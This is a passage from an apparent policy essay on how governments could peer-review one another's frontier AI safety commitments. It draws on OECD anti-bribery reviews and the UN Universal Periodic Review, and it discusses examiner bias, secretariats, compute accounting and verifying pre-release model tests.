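Suppose the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference's assessment reviewed one another under the Working Group's rule that each party examines two others in a cycle. Each review would have two examining countries, making 48 places in total. The nine countries with testing experience would fill only 18 of those places, so at least six reviews would have no examiner from any of the nine. To cover every review, those nine would have to examine about three countries each.

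A common pool of reviewers would use scarce experts better. Governments would nominate individuals, and the organisers would choose those with the skills each review needed. Specialists in model testing could then concentrate on the countries that develop frontier models.

However, many of the specialists would come from those same countries. The United States has several of the leading developers and an institute that helped lead the first joint test. In a statement from its parent agency, NIST (2026), the institute promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. American experts might therefore end up setting the standard for judging American policy.

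The pool could bar experts from reviewing their own country. Enough people would remain to review the United States, because seven of the network's nine other members have run models in at least one joint test. But the rule would exclude some of the people who know American models best, and the remaining examiners might still depend on American companies for access. It also would not prevent allies from doing each other favours.

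Another reply is that much of a review does not require testing a model. A financial or nuclear supervisor can ask how many staff read the test results, what they did about a bad result and how long they took. Argentina helped to examine the United States for the Working Group, although the United States led the group in enforcement. This reply seems good for questions about supervision, but it is weaker when the examiners must decide whether the safety tests were any good. For that, they would need specialists and a published method that other countries could repeat.

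A pool could also repeat the division of labour in the joint tests, with poorer countries supplying translations and tasks while richer ones ran the models. To prevent this, Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant lead at least one part of a joint test, including the scoring, and have its own access to models and computing power. They also want participants to be free to publish separately and keep using the tools they helped build.

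Many African governments would find this easier to do together. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes a single AI safety institute for the continent, with access to advanced computing. Such an institute could train examiners for countries that cannot afford an institute of their own. Some evaluation is already affordable. Adan and colleagues describe a South African team that built and ran a language benchmark on university hardware and rented cloud computing, without external funding. However, the team relied on volunteers, and testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities would cost much more.

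### A stronger secretariat

Permanent staff can make up for some of the examiners' weaknesses. The OECD Secretariat drafts the Working Group's reports, so a review does not depend entirely on four visiting experts. A secretariat for AI reviews could also design one short questionnaire, collect public information before asking governments for it, and keep records from one review to the next. These measures would help governments that struggle with paperwork, but they would not give a regulator to a country that lacks one.

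The institutes' network is still some way from this. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that Britain became the network's coordinator when it took its current name. A member state can organise meetings and publish guidance, but it would be in an awkward position if it also had to draft the report on its own AI policy or an ally's.

An independent secretariat would have to compete with AI companies for staff, which even the EU finds difficult. It could borrow experts from national institutes for a few months at a time and keep a small permanent team. Its funding should come from compulsory contributions that increase with national income, since the APRM's flat subscription burdened poor members and still raised too little. But if a few governments paid most of the members' contributions, as they did in the APRM, the secretariat might hesitate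 to criticise them.

### Duties that depend on a state's role

The World Internet Conference argues that responsibilities should reflect each actor's actual control over models, their interfaces and their applications. Among governments, this would mean giving the most demanding duties to countries where companies develop frontier models.

| State's role | Main duties | Examiners needed |
|---|---|---|
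| **Develops frontier models** | Require safety tests before release, check the results and act on them | Specialists in model testing and experienced supervisors from other industries |
| **Hosts large data centres** | Know which customers use very large amounts of computing power, and answer other governments' enquiries | Specialists in data centres and officials used to checking company records |
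| **Only uses AI** | Report serious incidents and check the systems that public bodies buy | Regulators and auditors, including people who know the local languages |

A country that only used AI could then have a short review, perhaps without a visit. In a full APRM review, the 183 indicators place much the same burden on every country. The APRM's targeted reviews are cheaper, as Semela notes, but the government under review chooses the subject. It could not do so if its role determined its duties.

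Governments would still have an incentive to understate their role. Examiners should therefore decide which duties apply and reassess them in every cycle, because a country can become a major host within a few years by approving new data centres. Bonucci and Daniel similarly argue that scrutiny of anti-bribery enforcement should depend on what a state is doing now, since even an established enforcer can quickly reduce its efforts.

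Light duties could also lead developers to move their work to countries with fewer obligations. To prevent this, a state would have to take on a developer's duties as soon as a company began training a frontier model on its territory, even if its next review was not yet due.

Countries that use AI but don't develop it should still have a say in the reviews of developers. They may see failures that tests elsewhere miss, as the trouble with Kiswahili suggests. A Kenyan incident report could help examiners check whether an American or European regulator was overlooking a problem, even if Kenya could not test for it.

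## How politics enters the findings

Even skilled examiners can produce a biased report, because they work for governments that have allies and rivals, as well as their own records to protect. They may clear a state that has broken its commitments or accuse one that has kept them.

A review can be useless because it clears lax states or because it condemns enforcing ones. In the earlier example of two states and one rule, a review made it worthwhile to enforce the rule only if (p − q)c was above 1, where p is the chance that examiners condemn a lax state, q is the chance that they condemn an enforcing one, and c is the harm a state suffers from being condemned. Suppose a panel of rivals condemns 90 percent of lax states and 60 percent of enforcing ones, while a panel of allies condemns 30 percent of lax states and no enforcing ones. In both cases p − q is 0.3, so c must be above about 3.3.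 The allies can raise p − q only by condemning more lax states, whereas the rivals already condemn nearly all of those and mainly need to condemn fewer enforcing ones.

### From the choice of examiners to the press release

In the UN's Universal Periodic Review (UPR), any member state can comment on the reviewed state's human rights record, but they share only 140 minutes. *The relational politics of shame* (Terman and Voeten, 2017) explains that this time limit encourages governments under review to ask friendly states to speak. Tunisia was reviewed in 2008, less than three years before an uprising overthrew its president. Of the 64 states that spoke, more than 50 congratulated Tunisia. Japan called it a model of democracy, and France avoided the subject of torture.

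The Working Group tries to include examiners from a similar legal system, who understand the law more quickly. But *The authority of peer reviews among states* (Jongen, 2018) reports that delegates thought neighbours and countries with similar legal systems were sometimes more lenient towards each other. Several admitted doing this themselves.

The choice of questions can have the same effect. In the UPR, governments tend to ask their adversaries about subjects that threaten a regime's hold on power, and their friends about safer subjects. A standard questionnaire limits this, but it may favour the country whose law inspired it. The Anti-Bribery Convention largely follows the American Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, so the United States had a head start in meeting it. A government whose AI law became the model for an international standard would have a similar advantage.

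Delegates negotiating the text are also thinking about their own countries' next review. Jongen found that a recommendation to one state becomes a standard for later evaluations, which gives a delegate whose country has the same weakness a reason to oppose it. Delegates whose countries have already received a demanding recommendation partly correct for this in the plenary by insisting that it apply to others too.

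Heads of state seem more deferential than the examiners. African leaders praised South Africa's first progress report, and the finding on xenophobia appeared in the second review because the examiners repeated it. The evidence for this deference is thin because the leaders discuss the reports among themselves.

Delegates bargain over the press statement because it is the part of a review that most people will see. One delegate told Jongen that the Working Group sometimes spends more time on the press release than on the report. Another said that their country did not want to look inferior to a particular member. This fear is useful when it leads to reform, but it can also lead delegates to get critical sentences deleted.

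Finally, the government under review decides how to use the findings at home. Carraro's *When Recommendations Collide* draws on 22 interviews about the UPR and the UN treaty bodies, the expert committees that monitor human rights treaties. If a UPR recommendation repeats a committee's advice in softer words, a government may carry out the softer version and treat that as enough.

### Evidence from 41,000 recommendations

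Terman and Voeten analysed 41,066 recommendations from the first 20 sessions of the UPR, which began in 2008. Each recommendation is attributed to the government that made it, and the reviewed state must publicly accept or decline it. Researchers can therefore compare how a state responds to friends and to others, which they cannot do with the Working Group's collective reports.

Each recommendation was graded from 1 to 3 by how much it demanded. Grade 1 recommendations offered praise or made minimal requests, such as sharing best practices, and states accepted 96 percent of them. Grade 2 recommendations gave general encouragement, and states accepted 84 percent. Grade 3 recommendations demanded a change in behaviour, and states accepted 56 percent.

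Terman and Voeten first estimated, for every pairing of a reviewed state with a possible reviewer, whether the reviewer spoke and how severe its comments were. They then estimated whether the reviewed state accepted each recommendation, comparing recommendations of the same grade and on similar subjects. They also adjusted for the tendency of some governments to be harsh towards everyone and of some to accept nearly everything. Their main measure of political closeness was how similarly two countries voted in the UN General Assembly.

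| The reviewing state | Severity of its comments (1–3) | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| **Votes more like the reviewed state, by one standard deviation** | 0.13 lower | 6 points higher |
| **Is its formal military ally** | 0.04 to 0.06 lower | 1 to 3 points higher |
| **Supplies it with arms** | No clear difference | 5 to 6 points higher |
| **Buys arms from it** | 0.08 to 0.09 lower | Not tested |

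The effect of a formal alliance on whether countries accept recommendations is clear only when the analysis leaves out voting. Donors were also gentler towards countries that received a large share of their aid, but it is uncertain whether those countries accepted more of the donors' recommendations.

Terman and Voeten attribute the pattern to what criticism reveals about the critic's motives. A government expects its enemies to criticise it and can dismiss their criticism as hostility. A friend has little to gain from criticising and may damage the relationship, so the government concludes that the friend really cares about the issue. Such criticism was not rare, as military allies made 1,454 recommendations of the most demanding grade.

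It's less clear that friendship helps overall. About 42 of every 100 recommendations were demands for change, and states accepted 56 percent of those, or about 24. When the reviewer is one standard deviation closer, states accept 64 percent of such demands, a rise of 8 points. But the fall of 0.13 in severity equals moving 13 of every 100 recommendations down by one grade. If all 13 had been demands for change, only 29 would remain, and the state would accept about 19. On this rough calculation, friendship increases the number of accepted demands only if it removes fewer than about five of the 42.

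The acceptance rate may also be higher because friends find out in advance what a government is willing to accept, and then recommend it. Terman and Voeten compare recommendations by their grade and broad subject, but two demands of the same grade can differ a lot in difficulty. They also do not measure whether human rights improved. Still, governments do seem more likely to act on recommendations they accept. Terman and Voeten cite a study by the non-profit UPR Info, which found that states had at least partly implemented 48 percent of accepted recommendations after two and a half years, compared with 19 percent of the others.

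The study also cannot establish whether friends are too soft, rivals are too harsh, or both, because it shows only that friends are gentler than others. The comments were not purely political, since states with better records on torture, killings and similar abuses made more severe recommendations to states with worse ones.

### What participants think of the findings

For *Promoting Compliance with Human Rights* (2019), Carraro surveyed participants in the UPR and the treaty bodies and conducted 40 interviews. Most respondents thought the UPR put considerable pressure on governments, but only half thought it gave a largely or completely accurate overview of their performance. Interviewees considered most recommendations objective and well informed, but attributed others to political motives or ignorance of the country. One interviewee expected that, with the country names removed, readers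 could tell from the treaty bodies' reports on Finland and China which country respected human rights more, but would have trouble telling from the UPR reports.

A large majority of respondents rated the treaty bodies as accurate, but the respondents included members of these expert committees, who were judging their own work. On a separate question about whether recommendations were feasible, 77 percent of committee members gave one of the two highest ratings, compared with 53 percent of diplomats. The treaty bodies' advantage in accuracy may therefore be smaller than it looks, although diplomats in the Universal Periodic Review (UPR) also had reason to rate their own process favorably.

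Jongen's comparison of three anti-corruption reviews is more relevant to AI commitments because it includes the Working Group. The other two are the UN's review and the Council of Europe's Group of States against Corruption (GRECO). The comparison draws on 272 survey responses and 45 interviews. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 4, where 4 is best.

| | GRECO | Working Group | UN review |
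|---|---|---|---|
| **Absence of political bias** | 2.97 | 2.44 | 2.60 |
| **Accuracy of its overview** | 3.07 | 2.96 | 2.68 |
| **Pressure from other states** | 2.69 | 2.92 | 2.30 |

Participants in the Working Group rated it the most biased of the three reviews, but also gave it the highest score for pressure and a fairly high one for accuracy. The UN review scored better on bias, perhaps because its members have less to dispute. They do not discuss individual country reports in plenary, and the reviewed state must agree to its own report.

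The Working Group and GRECO adopt reports in nearly the same way, so the adoption rules cannot explain the difference in perceived bias. Some delegates pointed to the United States, which sends large, well-prepared delegations and sits on the Working Group's management committee. Several added that American involvement helps the group press states that are falling behind. But the United States also belongs to GRECO, so its membership alone does not explain the difference.

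Commercial rivalry may be part of the explanation. A country that prosecutes foreign bribery can lose export contracts to one that does not. GRECO, by contrast, examines subjects such as the funding of political parties, where foreign competitors have less at stake. Reviews of AI commitments would resemble the Working Group's reviews in this respect, because a strict regulator could slow down its country's developers while foreign ones caught up.

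### Reviewing Russia

The Working Group's dealings with Russia show how a collapse in relations affects a review. The OECD (2016) said that Russia had failed to make it a crime to offer a bribe to a foreign official, among other weaknesses. The group had first made its key recommendations in 2012 and 2013 and was already requiring Russia to report more often. In *Russia is ready for its Phase 3 evaluation* (OECD, 2019), the group offered to begin that evaluation if Russia brought its bribery offence closer to the convention by October 2020.

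After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the OECD's anti-bribery group sought legal advice on what steps it could take, according to MLex's *OECD anti-bribery group seeks legal advice on Russian membership*. The OECD suspended Russia from the group's other work but kept it under review. This was sensible, because expelling Russia completely to punish it for the war would also have freed it from scrutiny.

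A state that has a duty to undergo review can still refuse examiners visas, and its officials can still decline to answer questions. Russia has less reason to cooperate now that it can no longer take part in most of the group's work. Its government could easily dismiss any new criticism as retaliation for the war. The older findings are harder to dismiss because the group made its main recommendations before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. A review of AI commitments should therefore record its first findings early, while relations between the parties still allow it.

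### Safeguards against leniency

Consensus minus one stops the reviewed state from vetoing its own report. But delegates told Jongen that it encourages states to trade favours, although the plenary limits the damage. Terman and Voeten tested for similar trading in the Universal Periodic Review and found that states due for review in the same year were no more lenient than others. This test would miss favours that governments repay in a later year.

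Requiring every other party to agree to the report does not protect the reviewed state from false accusation, because a rival can refuse to adopt a report that clears it. If adoption required only three-quarters of the other parties, no single friend or enemy could block the result. However, a large alliance might outvote everyone else, and a government could dismiss a report that passed on a divided vote.

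Uniform questions prevent friendly examiners from leaving out an awkward subject. But these questions may miss problems specific to one country, so the Working Group adds a supplementary questionnaire. Examiners can still show bias in choosing the extra questions, so they should publish them and explain why they asked them.

Outside evidence makes it harder for examiners to overlook a failure. In the repeat review of Britain, for example, documents from a court case filled gaps the government had left. In the UPR, campaign groups can submit information, but only governments make recommendations. Outside evidence could also make a state with a free press and independent courts look worse than one that keeps its failures secret, because open countries produce more evidence against themselves. Examiners can reduce this problem by reporting each refusal to answer as a finding.

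A drafting secretariat helps reduce both errors because the same staff can compare how examiners treated different countries. Carraro recommends a stronger role for the UN Secretariat and a shared database of recommendations. Anyone could then check whether two states with the same weakness had received the same advice. However, a secretariat costs money and may hesitate to offend its main funders.

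Collective drafting also hides who made a criticism. A government then cannot reject a recommendation as its rival's work, but it does not learn when an ally is unhappy, and Terman and Voeten think knowing this makes criticism persuasive. The parties could get both benefits by adopting one report together and letting individual governments publicly endorse the recommendations they care about most.

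### Safeguards against false accusation

Expert examiners are less likely to condemn a state out of ignorance, and Jongen's interviewees also thought them less political than diplomats. But they are not entirely independent. ISHR (2023), a human rights organisation, notes that governments nominate even the members of the UN treaty bodies, who serve as individuals.

Independence also seems to reduce a review's influence. Carraro (2017), in *A double-edged sword*, found that the treaty bodies' recommendations carry little political weight, whereas the UPR puts pressure on states but often seems unfair to some groups of them. Expertise itself is probably not the problem, since a survey of five peer reviews, summarised in FASoS Research's *Open access article published in 'Cooperation and Conflict'*, found that participants' expertise did not explain how much pressure a review exerted. The Working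 Group, which exerts a lot of pressure, consists mainly of experts who work for governments. The best examiners for an AI review may therefore be technical officials who can judge the evidence and whose governments will support their conclusions.

Publishing dissents lets the reviewed state show where it thinks the examiners are wrong. If examiners may also publish dissents, those who wanted a harsher finding can expose leniency. But a government can quote a dissent at home and ignore the rest of the report. To limit this, the rules could require dissenters to identify the finding they dispute and give evidence against it. Mbeki's reply that the xenophobia finding was "simply not true" would not have met that standard.

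### The United States and China

If the United States and China reviewed each other's AI commitments directly, false accusation would be the more obvious danger, because they are strategic rivals and much of the evidence would be ambiguous. For example, American examiners might learn that a Chinese regulator had never rejected any developer's safety tests and conclude that it did not read them, even though the developers might have done the tests well. Chinese examiners could draw the same unfair conclusion about an American agency.

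Even accurate criticism might achieve little if it comes from a rival. Terman argues in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* that governments readily denounce their rivals' human rights abuses, but that this often backfires, and that criticism from a friend works better. AI safety may be different, because a government has its own reasons to prevent an accident at home. But a regulator that wanted stricter tests could still find it harder to argue for them once a rival government had demanded them.

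The United States and China should not examine each other. A panel from third countries could review both, and each reviewed state could reject a few candidates for the panel without giving a reason. The two countries could still send evidence and questions to the secretariat, which would ask both of them the same core questions. Many third countries depend on one of the two for trade or technology, so the panel should include some that depend on the United States and some that depend on China.

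The examiners should be able to conclude that they could not establish whether a state had complied. Otherwise they would have to accuse or clear it on weak evidence. A secretive government might be comfortable with an inconclusive verdict, so the examiners should list in their report any information they requested but did not receive. If a state received an inconclusive verdict in two consecutive reviews, the other parties could reasonably treat its refusal to provide information as a failure to cooperate.

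These safeguards work only if both countries take part. The United States did not attend its own Universal Periodic Review in November 2025. The Human Rights Council responded with a decision on non-cooperation, adopted without a vote, according to the United Nations. China was among the countries that spoke at the meeting. If a major power stayed away from a review of its AI commitments, the review would need to continue using outside evidence, though the result would be less complete and easier to reject.

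The two rivals might also be too lenient with each other. If both governments wanted to protect their leading developers from strict supervision, they could agree to overlook each other's failures. Examiners from third countries would make such a bargain harder to keep, which is another reason to use them.

### Reviews among allies

A British review of the United States would more likely be too lenient. In the UN's Universal Periodic Review of human rights, states that bought arms were gentler when reviewing their suppliers. Countries that rely on American AI models and chips might be similarly gentle with the United States. Britain has a further reason to be lenient, because its AI Security Institute needs American companies to give it access to their models voluntarily.

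Evidence from the UN's Universal Periodic Review (UPR) suggests that allies would be more persuasive than other governments when they did criticize. But this may not apply equally in both directions. Terman and Voeten expected arms suppliers to influence their buyers, and tested only whether buyers accepted their suppliers' recommendations. American criticism of Britain may therefore carry more weight than British criticism of the United States.

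Reviews among allies need at least one examiner from outside the alliance, a fixed set of questions, and evidence from people who work for neither government. Letting the reviewed state reject examiners would be a mistake, because it could remove the few critics. The secretariat could also publish its first draft of the recommendations beside the final version. Delegates might then speak less frankly, but readers could see what an ally had removed.

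## What a review of AI commitments could check

Examiners can find that a state broke a promise only if the promise is precise enough to judge. A simple test is whether two competent examiners with the same evidence would reach the same verdict. Most promises governments had made to one another about frontier AI by December 2026 fail this test.

### What governments have promised

The most formal commitment is a treaty. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It takes effect only when five states have ratified it, including at least three of the organisation's members, as Wahl notes in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, among them the United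 States, Britain, Canada and Japan. The EU's ratification, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced in May, was the only one, so the convention was not yet in force.

Once the convention is in force, each party must report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply it. Examiners would easily agree on whether a state had sent its report, but they would often disagree about whether its measures met the convention's requirements. Parties must require tests of AI systems before first use "where appropriate", so a government that requires none can say that tests were not appropriate. The convention also excludes national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and mostly leaves out research on systems that are not yet available for use. This last exclusion could cover much of what a frontier developer does before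 a release.

Each party also chooses how to deal with private companies, which build most frontier models. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to these companies, and Ukraine that it would take "other appropriate measures". The EU said it would use its AI Act, which makes its commitment much easier to check because examiners could ask whether the EU was enforcing a detailed law, rather than whether it had respected a principle.

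Summit declarations are less formal. The United States and China both signed the declaration from the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, but it mostly recorded shared concerns and an intention to cooperate. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) is more specific. Nine governments, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, signed it on 9 November 2026, along with nine companies. The governments promised to offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks. Examiners could check whether such a channel exists and whether the law protects the people who use it.

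The signatories in Paris also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. They set no deadline and did not define "non-sensitive", so each government can decide for itself what the term covers. Governments, researchers and developers made the promise jointly, so each can claim that another was responsible for publishing.

By September 2026, leaders and ministers from about 20 countries and the European Commission had endorsed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It calls on companies to adopt mandatory testing before deployment and on governments to share reports of serious incidents. Leaders who endorsed it did not promise to pass laws requiring such testing. According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and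 India had not endorsed the statement when it came out.

Britain wants to go further during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) proposes a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
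- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third commitment comes closest to being checkable, because examiners could ask which experts had access to which models. Nobody could establish that a state had broken the fourth. The British AI Security Institute plans to publish more detailed standards for discussion, which may help.

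Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the United States and China to join. This seems right, since the two countries have about 90 percent of the computing power in the world's leading AI supercomputers, according to allAfrica's *AI Explained* (2026), a summary of the first report by a UN scientific panel. Britain intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). An early review of Britain, which proposed the compact, might therefore find no dedicated AI law to examine.

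The UN processes create even fewer duties. The UN panel has 40 experts, who serve in their personal capacity, and its role is scientific, not regulatory. Finlay (2026) argues in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* that a roadmap for dealing with AI's risks already exists, but examiners could hold a state to it only after that state had agreed to follow it.

In the United States, the most recent promises come from companies. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six of them signed a joint commitment with the White House in September 2026 on independent audits and internal controls. A review between governments would have nothing to check here unless the American government also promised other states that it would supervise those companies.

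The table rates the main commitments.

| Commitment | Status in late 2026 | Precision | Could two examiners agree that a state had broken it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Convention: report within two years** | Not in force | High | Yes, because the report either arrived or did not |
| **Convention: require tests "where appropriate"** | Not in force | Low | Rarely |
| **Paris Declaration: channels for whistleblowers** | Signed | Medium | Yes if there is no channel, less often if there is a poor one |
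| **Paris Declaration: publish non-sensitive findings** | Signed | Low to medium | Only if a government tested models for years and published nothing |
| **Call for Control** | Open to more signatures | Low | No, because it mainly asks for action |
| **Manchester Compact** | Proposed | Low | Not without more detailed standards |

Better drafting would solve much of this. A government could replace the Paris promise on publication with a promise that, within 60 days of a model's release, its institute will publish the model's name, the dates and subjects of its tests, and the number of findings it has withheld. Keeping this promise would reveal no more about dangerous capabilities than keeping the original, but two examiners would almost always agree on whether the institute had kept it.

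### Reporting schemes that already exist

The OECD runs a voluntary reporting scheme for advanced AI, in which organisations that develop or deploy AI, rather than governments, file public reports. The scheme grew out of the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which the G7 countries launched under Japan's presidency. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) analyses 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026, under a version of the scheme that the OECD had simplified that year.

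Examiners could still use them. If a developer reports that outsiders test its models before release, the examiners can ask the national institute whether it was one of the testers. The form is also a good model for a questionnaire to governments, because several of its questions combine tick boxes with written answers. Readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see how each one carries it out.

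Two other schemes assess countries, but neither is a peer review, in which a government must answer other governments' questions about a specific promise. The OECD has an index of countries' progress in implementing its Recommendation on AI, a set of broad principles. The World Internet Conference scored 24 countries on 22 indicators, though it warned readers not to treat the result as a judgement or ranking of any country.

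Some proposals come close to peer review. The World Internet Conference wants countries to coordinate verification so that safety commitments can be "checked, compared and tracked over time". The Call for Control asks UN members to explore an international institution that could "enable verification". Ho and colleagues include reviews of national rules in their list of monitoring options.

The Council of Europe's AI convention may be the easiest place to start. Its parties will meet in a conference that can hold public hearings and make specific recommendations on how to apply the convention. The conference also decides the format and process for national reports, so it could plausibly ask two parties to examine each report and question the government that wrote it. But it must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, so a single party could block the idea. The review would also cover human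 rights, democracy and the rule of law, which overlap only partly with the dangers of frontier models.

### Which facts examiners can reach

The facts that bear on an AI commitment fall into three groups, and peer review suits two of them.

| Facts about | Typical questions | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| **Laws and budgets** | Does a statute require tests before release? How much did the institute spend on them? | Read statutes, accounts and staff lists |
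| **Supervisors' conduct** | Did the regulator read the results? What did it do after a bad one, and how quickly? | Read case files and interview officials, developers and outsiders |
| **Models and computing sites** | Can a model help someone build a biological weapon? Is a data centre training a model that nobody has declared? | Test the model, inspect the site or monitor it with technical tools |

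Even budgets can be hard to check from public accounts alone. In November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office described an extra £500 million in the British budget that has to cover tests of frontier models as well as cyber defences and the protection of public services such as schools. Examiners could confirm the total from public accounts, but they would have to ask for a breakdown to find out how much of it paid for tests.

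Peer review is well suited to establishing facts about supervisors. The Working Group already asks prosecutors why they closed a case, and an examiner can similarly ask an AI regulator why it accepted a developer's safety tests.

Peer review does not work for checking facts about models and machines, because the regulator may not know them either. If a developer tells its regulator that a data centre is running an ordinary chatbot, and the regulator believes it, examiners who interview the regulator will hear the same account. Interviewing more officials would add no evidence, because they would all be relying on the developer's claim.

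### How technical tools could feed a review

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* breaks the technical problem into four parts. Verifiers must confirm that a developer trained its declared models as it claims, and that the test results for those models are genuine. They must also account for all the computing in known data centres, and make sure that there are no hidden ones.

Accounting for computing means comparing the chip time available with the chip time declared. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 AI chips and a review covers 90 days, which makes 900,000 chip-days. The developer's declared work used 600,000. The other 300,000 could be idle time, maintenance or an undeclared model. Sensors recording the site's power use could help distinguish these, because busy chips draw much more power than idle ones. If the chips were busy, the examiners could ask the regulator whether it knew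 about the undeclared 300,000 chip-days and what it did about them.

A technical body that both sides trust could do the measuring. It would give the examiners a short result, such as "consistent with the declaration", "inconsistent" or "could not determine", without handing over the developer's code. The examiners would then investigate how the regulator had dealt with the same site. Examiners who had these results would be much harder to fool than those who relied only on interviews.

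*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six possible layers of verification. Three use technology: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. Determined states could probably get around all three until engineers make substantial progress. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence gathering. Governments could use these much sooner, but potential whistleblowers may stay loyal to their employer and interviewees may lie convincingly.

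The Paris promise to protect whistleblowers is therefore valuable in two ways. Examiners can check whether a government has kept it, and if so, whistleblowers can tell them things that the government does not know. An engineer who saw her company skip a test gives better evidence than a regulator who heard that the test went well. But her report would need to reach the examiners as well as her own government.

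Even if examiners measured a model perfectly and confirmed that it scored below an agreed danger level, someone would still have to show that a model with that score is safe. Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A country report should therefore state which tests an institute ran on a model, but not that the model is safe.

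### A worked example: tests before release

Suppose a state has promised that its AI safety institute tests frontier models before release. Before anyone sends a questionnaire, the parties must agree on what the promise means. A developer may give a model to a few customers months before the public gets it, use it internally even earlier, and update it afterwards. A workable version might read: "The institute will complete its tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before a developer on our territory gives a frontier model to anyone outside the company." The parties would also need criteria for which models count as frontier models.

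The secretariat then uses company announcements to compile its own list of models that developers in the country have released since the last review. It should do this before asking the government anything, because a government that supplies the list can leave out models it failed to test. In this example the list has 12 models.

The questionnaire asks for documents that an institute doing its job should already have:

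- the law or agreement that gives it access to each developer's models
- the dates on which it received each model, finished its tests and reported the results
- the version of the model that it tested, and what kind of access it had
- its written procedure for a bad result, and every case in which it used the procedure
- its requests for access that a developer refused or delayed
- its budget, staff numbers and computing resources for testing

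The government replies that the institute tested 10 of the 12 models. One developer refused access to the eleventh, and the institute did not know about the twelfth until its release. The state therefore promised something it did not control, since no institute can guarantee that it will test every model if access depends on developers' goodwill.

The examiners compare the dates for all ten tests, which takes an afternoon, and find that the institute finished one of them six days after the release. They also read four of the files in full, choosing them at random and naming them only on arrival so that nobody can tidy them up beforehand. If three of the ten files contained a serious problem, a random sample of four would have an 83 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only one did, the chance would be 40 percent. The examiners therefore add the file with the shortest time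 between access and release, where the testers are most likely to have rushed.

During the visit, the examiners interview people separately and ask them the same questions. The testers can explain how long they had, whether they could test the model without its safeguards, and what they had to leave out. The officials who received the results can explain what they did with them, and the developer's staff can say whether any result changed the release. The examiners also meet outside researchers and former employees without officials in the room. A current employee may fear both the government and the company, so the examiners should accept written evidence and keep the person's name from both.

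The most important comparison is between the model the institute tested and the one the developer released. In one of the files, the institute finished its tests on 1 March, but the developer continued to train the model for three weeks and released it in April. The institute had therefore tested a version of the model before release, but not the version the public got. To prevent this, the developer could record a digital fingerprint of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The institute would note the fingerprint when it ran the tests, and the developer would confirm at release that it still matched. An inspector might still have to check that the developer's servers were running that file, since the fingerprint alone cannot prove it.

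The examiners could also ask the institute to repeat one test on a released model while they watch. The result is unlikely to match the original exactly, because models give varying answers and developers often add safeguards at release. But if the institute cannot run the test, or cannot explain a very different result, the examiners have reason to question its work.

The country report might then reach these findings:

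| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| **Implementation** | Partial: the institute exists and has funding, but no law obliges developers to give it access |
| **Tests before release** | The dates show nine of 12 models tested in time, one tested late and two not tested |
| **Same version tested and released** | No in one of the five files that the examiners read |
| **Response to bad results** | One bad result, after which the developer delayed its release by two weeks |
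| **Quality of the tests** | Not established for one model, because the government withheld the results |

The recommendations should be as precise as the promise. A government could satisfy "Strengthen cooperation with developers" by holding one informal meeting with them. The next team could more easily check whether the government had followed a recommendation such as "Require developers by law to notify the institute at least 30 days before release, and again if they change the model after the tests."

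The table doesn't show whether the tests made anyone safer. The two-week delay in the release is a hopeful sign because it suggests that the institute's work affected a decision, but the developer may have needed the time anyway.

### What secrecy blocks

In the example, the examiners could not judge one set of tests because the government withheld the results. Real reviews would often have this problem, for at least three reasons. Test results about biological weapons could help someone build one. Developers want to protect their methods and unreleased models from competitors. Governments may also use classified information in their tests, or want to hide how a model could help their own intelligence agencies.

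An American executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). By early November, the Trump administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026).

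If the United States had made the promise in the example, examiners could read the order and list the models that American companies had released. They could also ask the companies what the government had tested, but they would be relying on those companies to describe the work of their own supervisor. Without the government's records, examiners could not tell whether it had tested models thoroughly or done little or nothing.

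An American agency might show examiners from a few trusted governments files that it would not release to the public, much as officials in the Working Group discuss real bribery cases in confidence. But the Working Group does not require a state to disclose anything its own laws protect. If an AI review had the same rule, a government could avoid most of the review by classifying its tests.

The parties should therefore agree in advance that once a model is public, no state may withhold its name, the dates of the tests, the subjects they covered or whether the institute asked for changes. None of this would help anyone build a weapon. A few examiners with security clearance could read the rest of the files in a secure room and take away only their conclusions. The other parties would have to trust the examiners, but that is better than having no conclusions.

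A government might refuse even the minimum. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that an agreement can treat refusal to cooperate as itself a violation. Examiners would then only need to show that they had asked for the files and the government had refused, without guessing what the files contained. Two examiners can easily agree on whether a government refused.

### Reviews that keep pace with the technology

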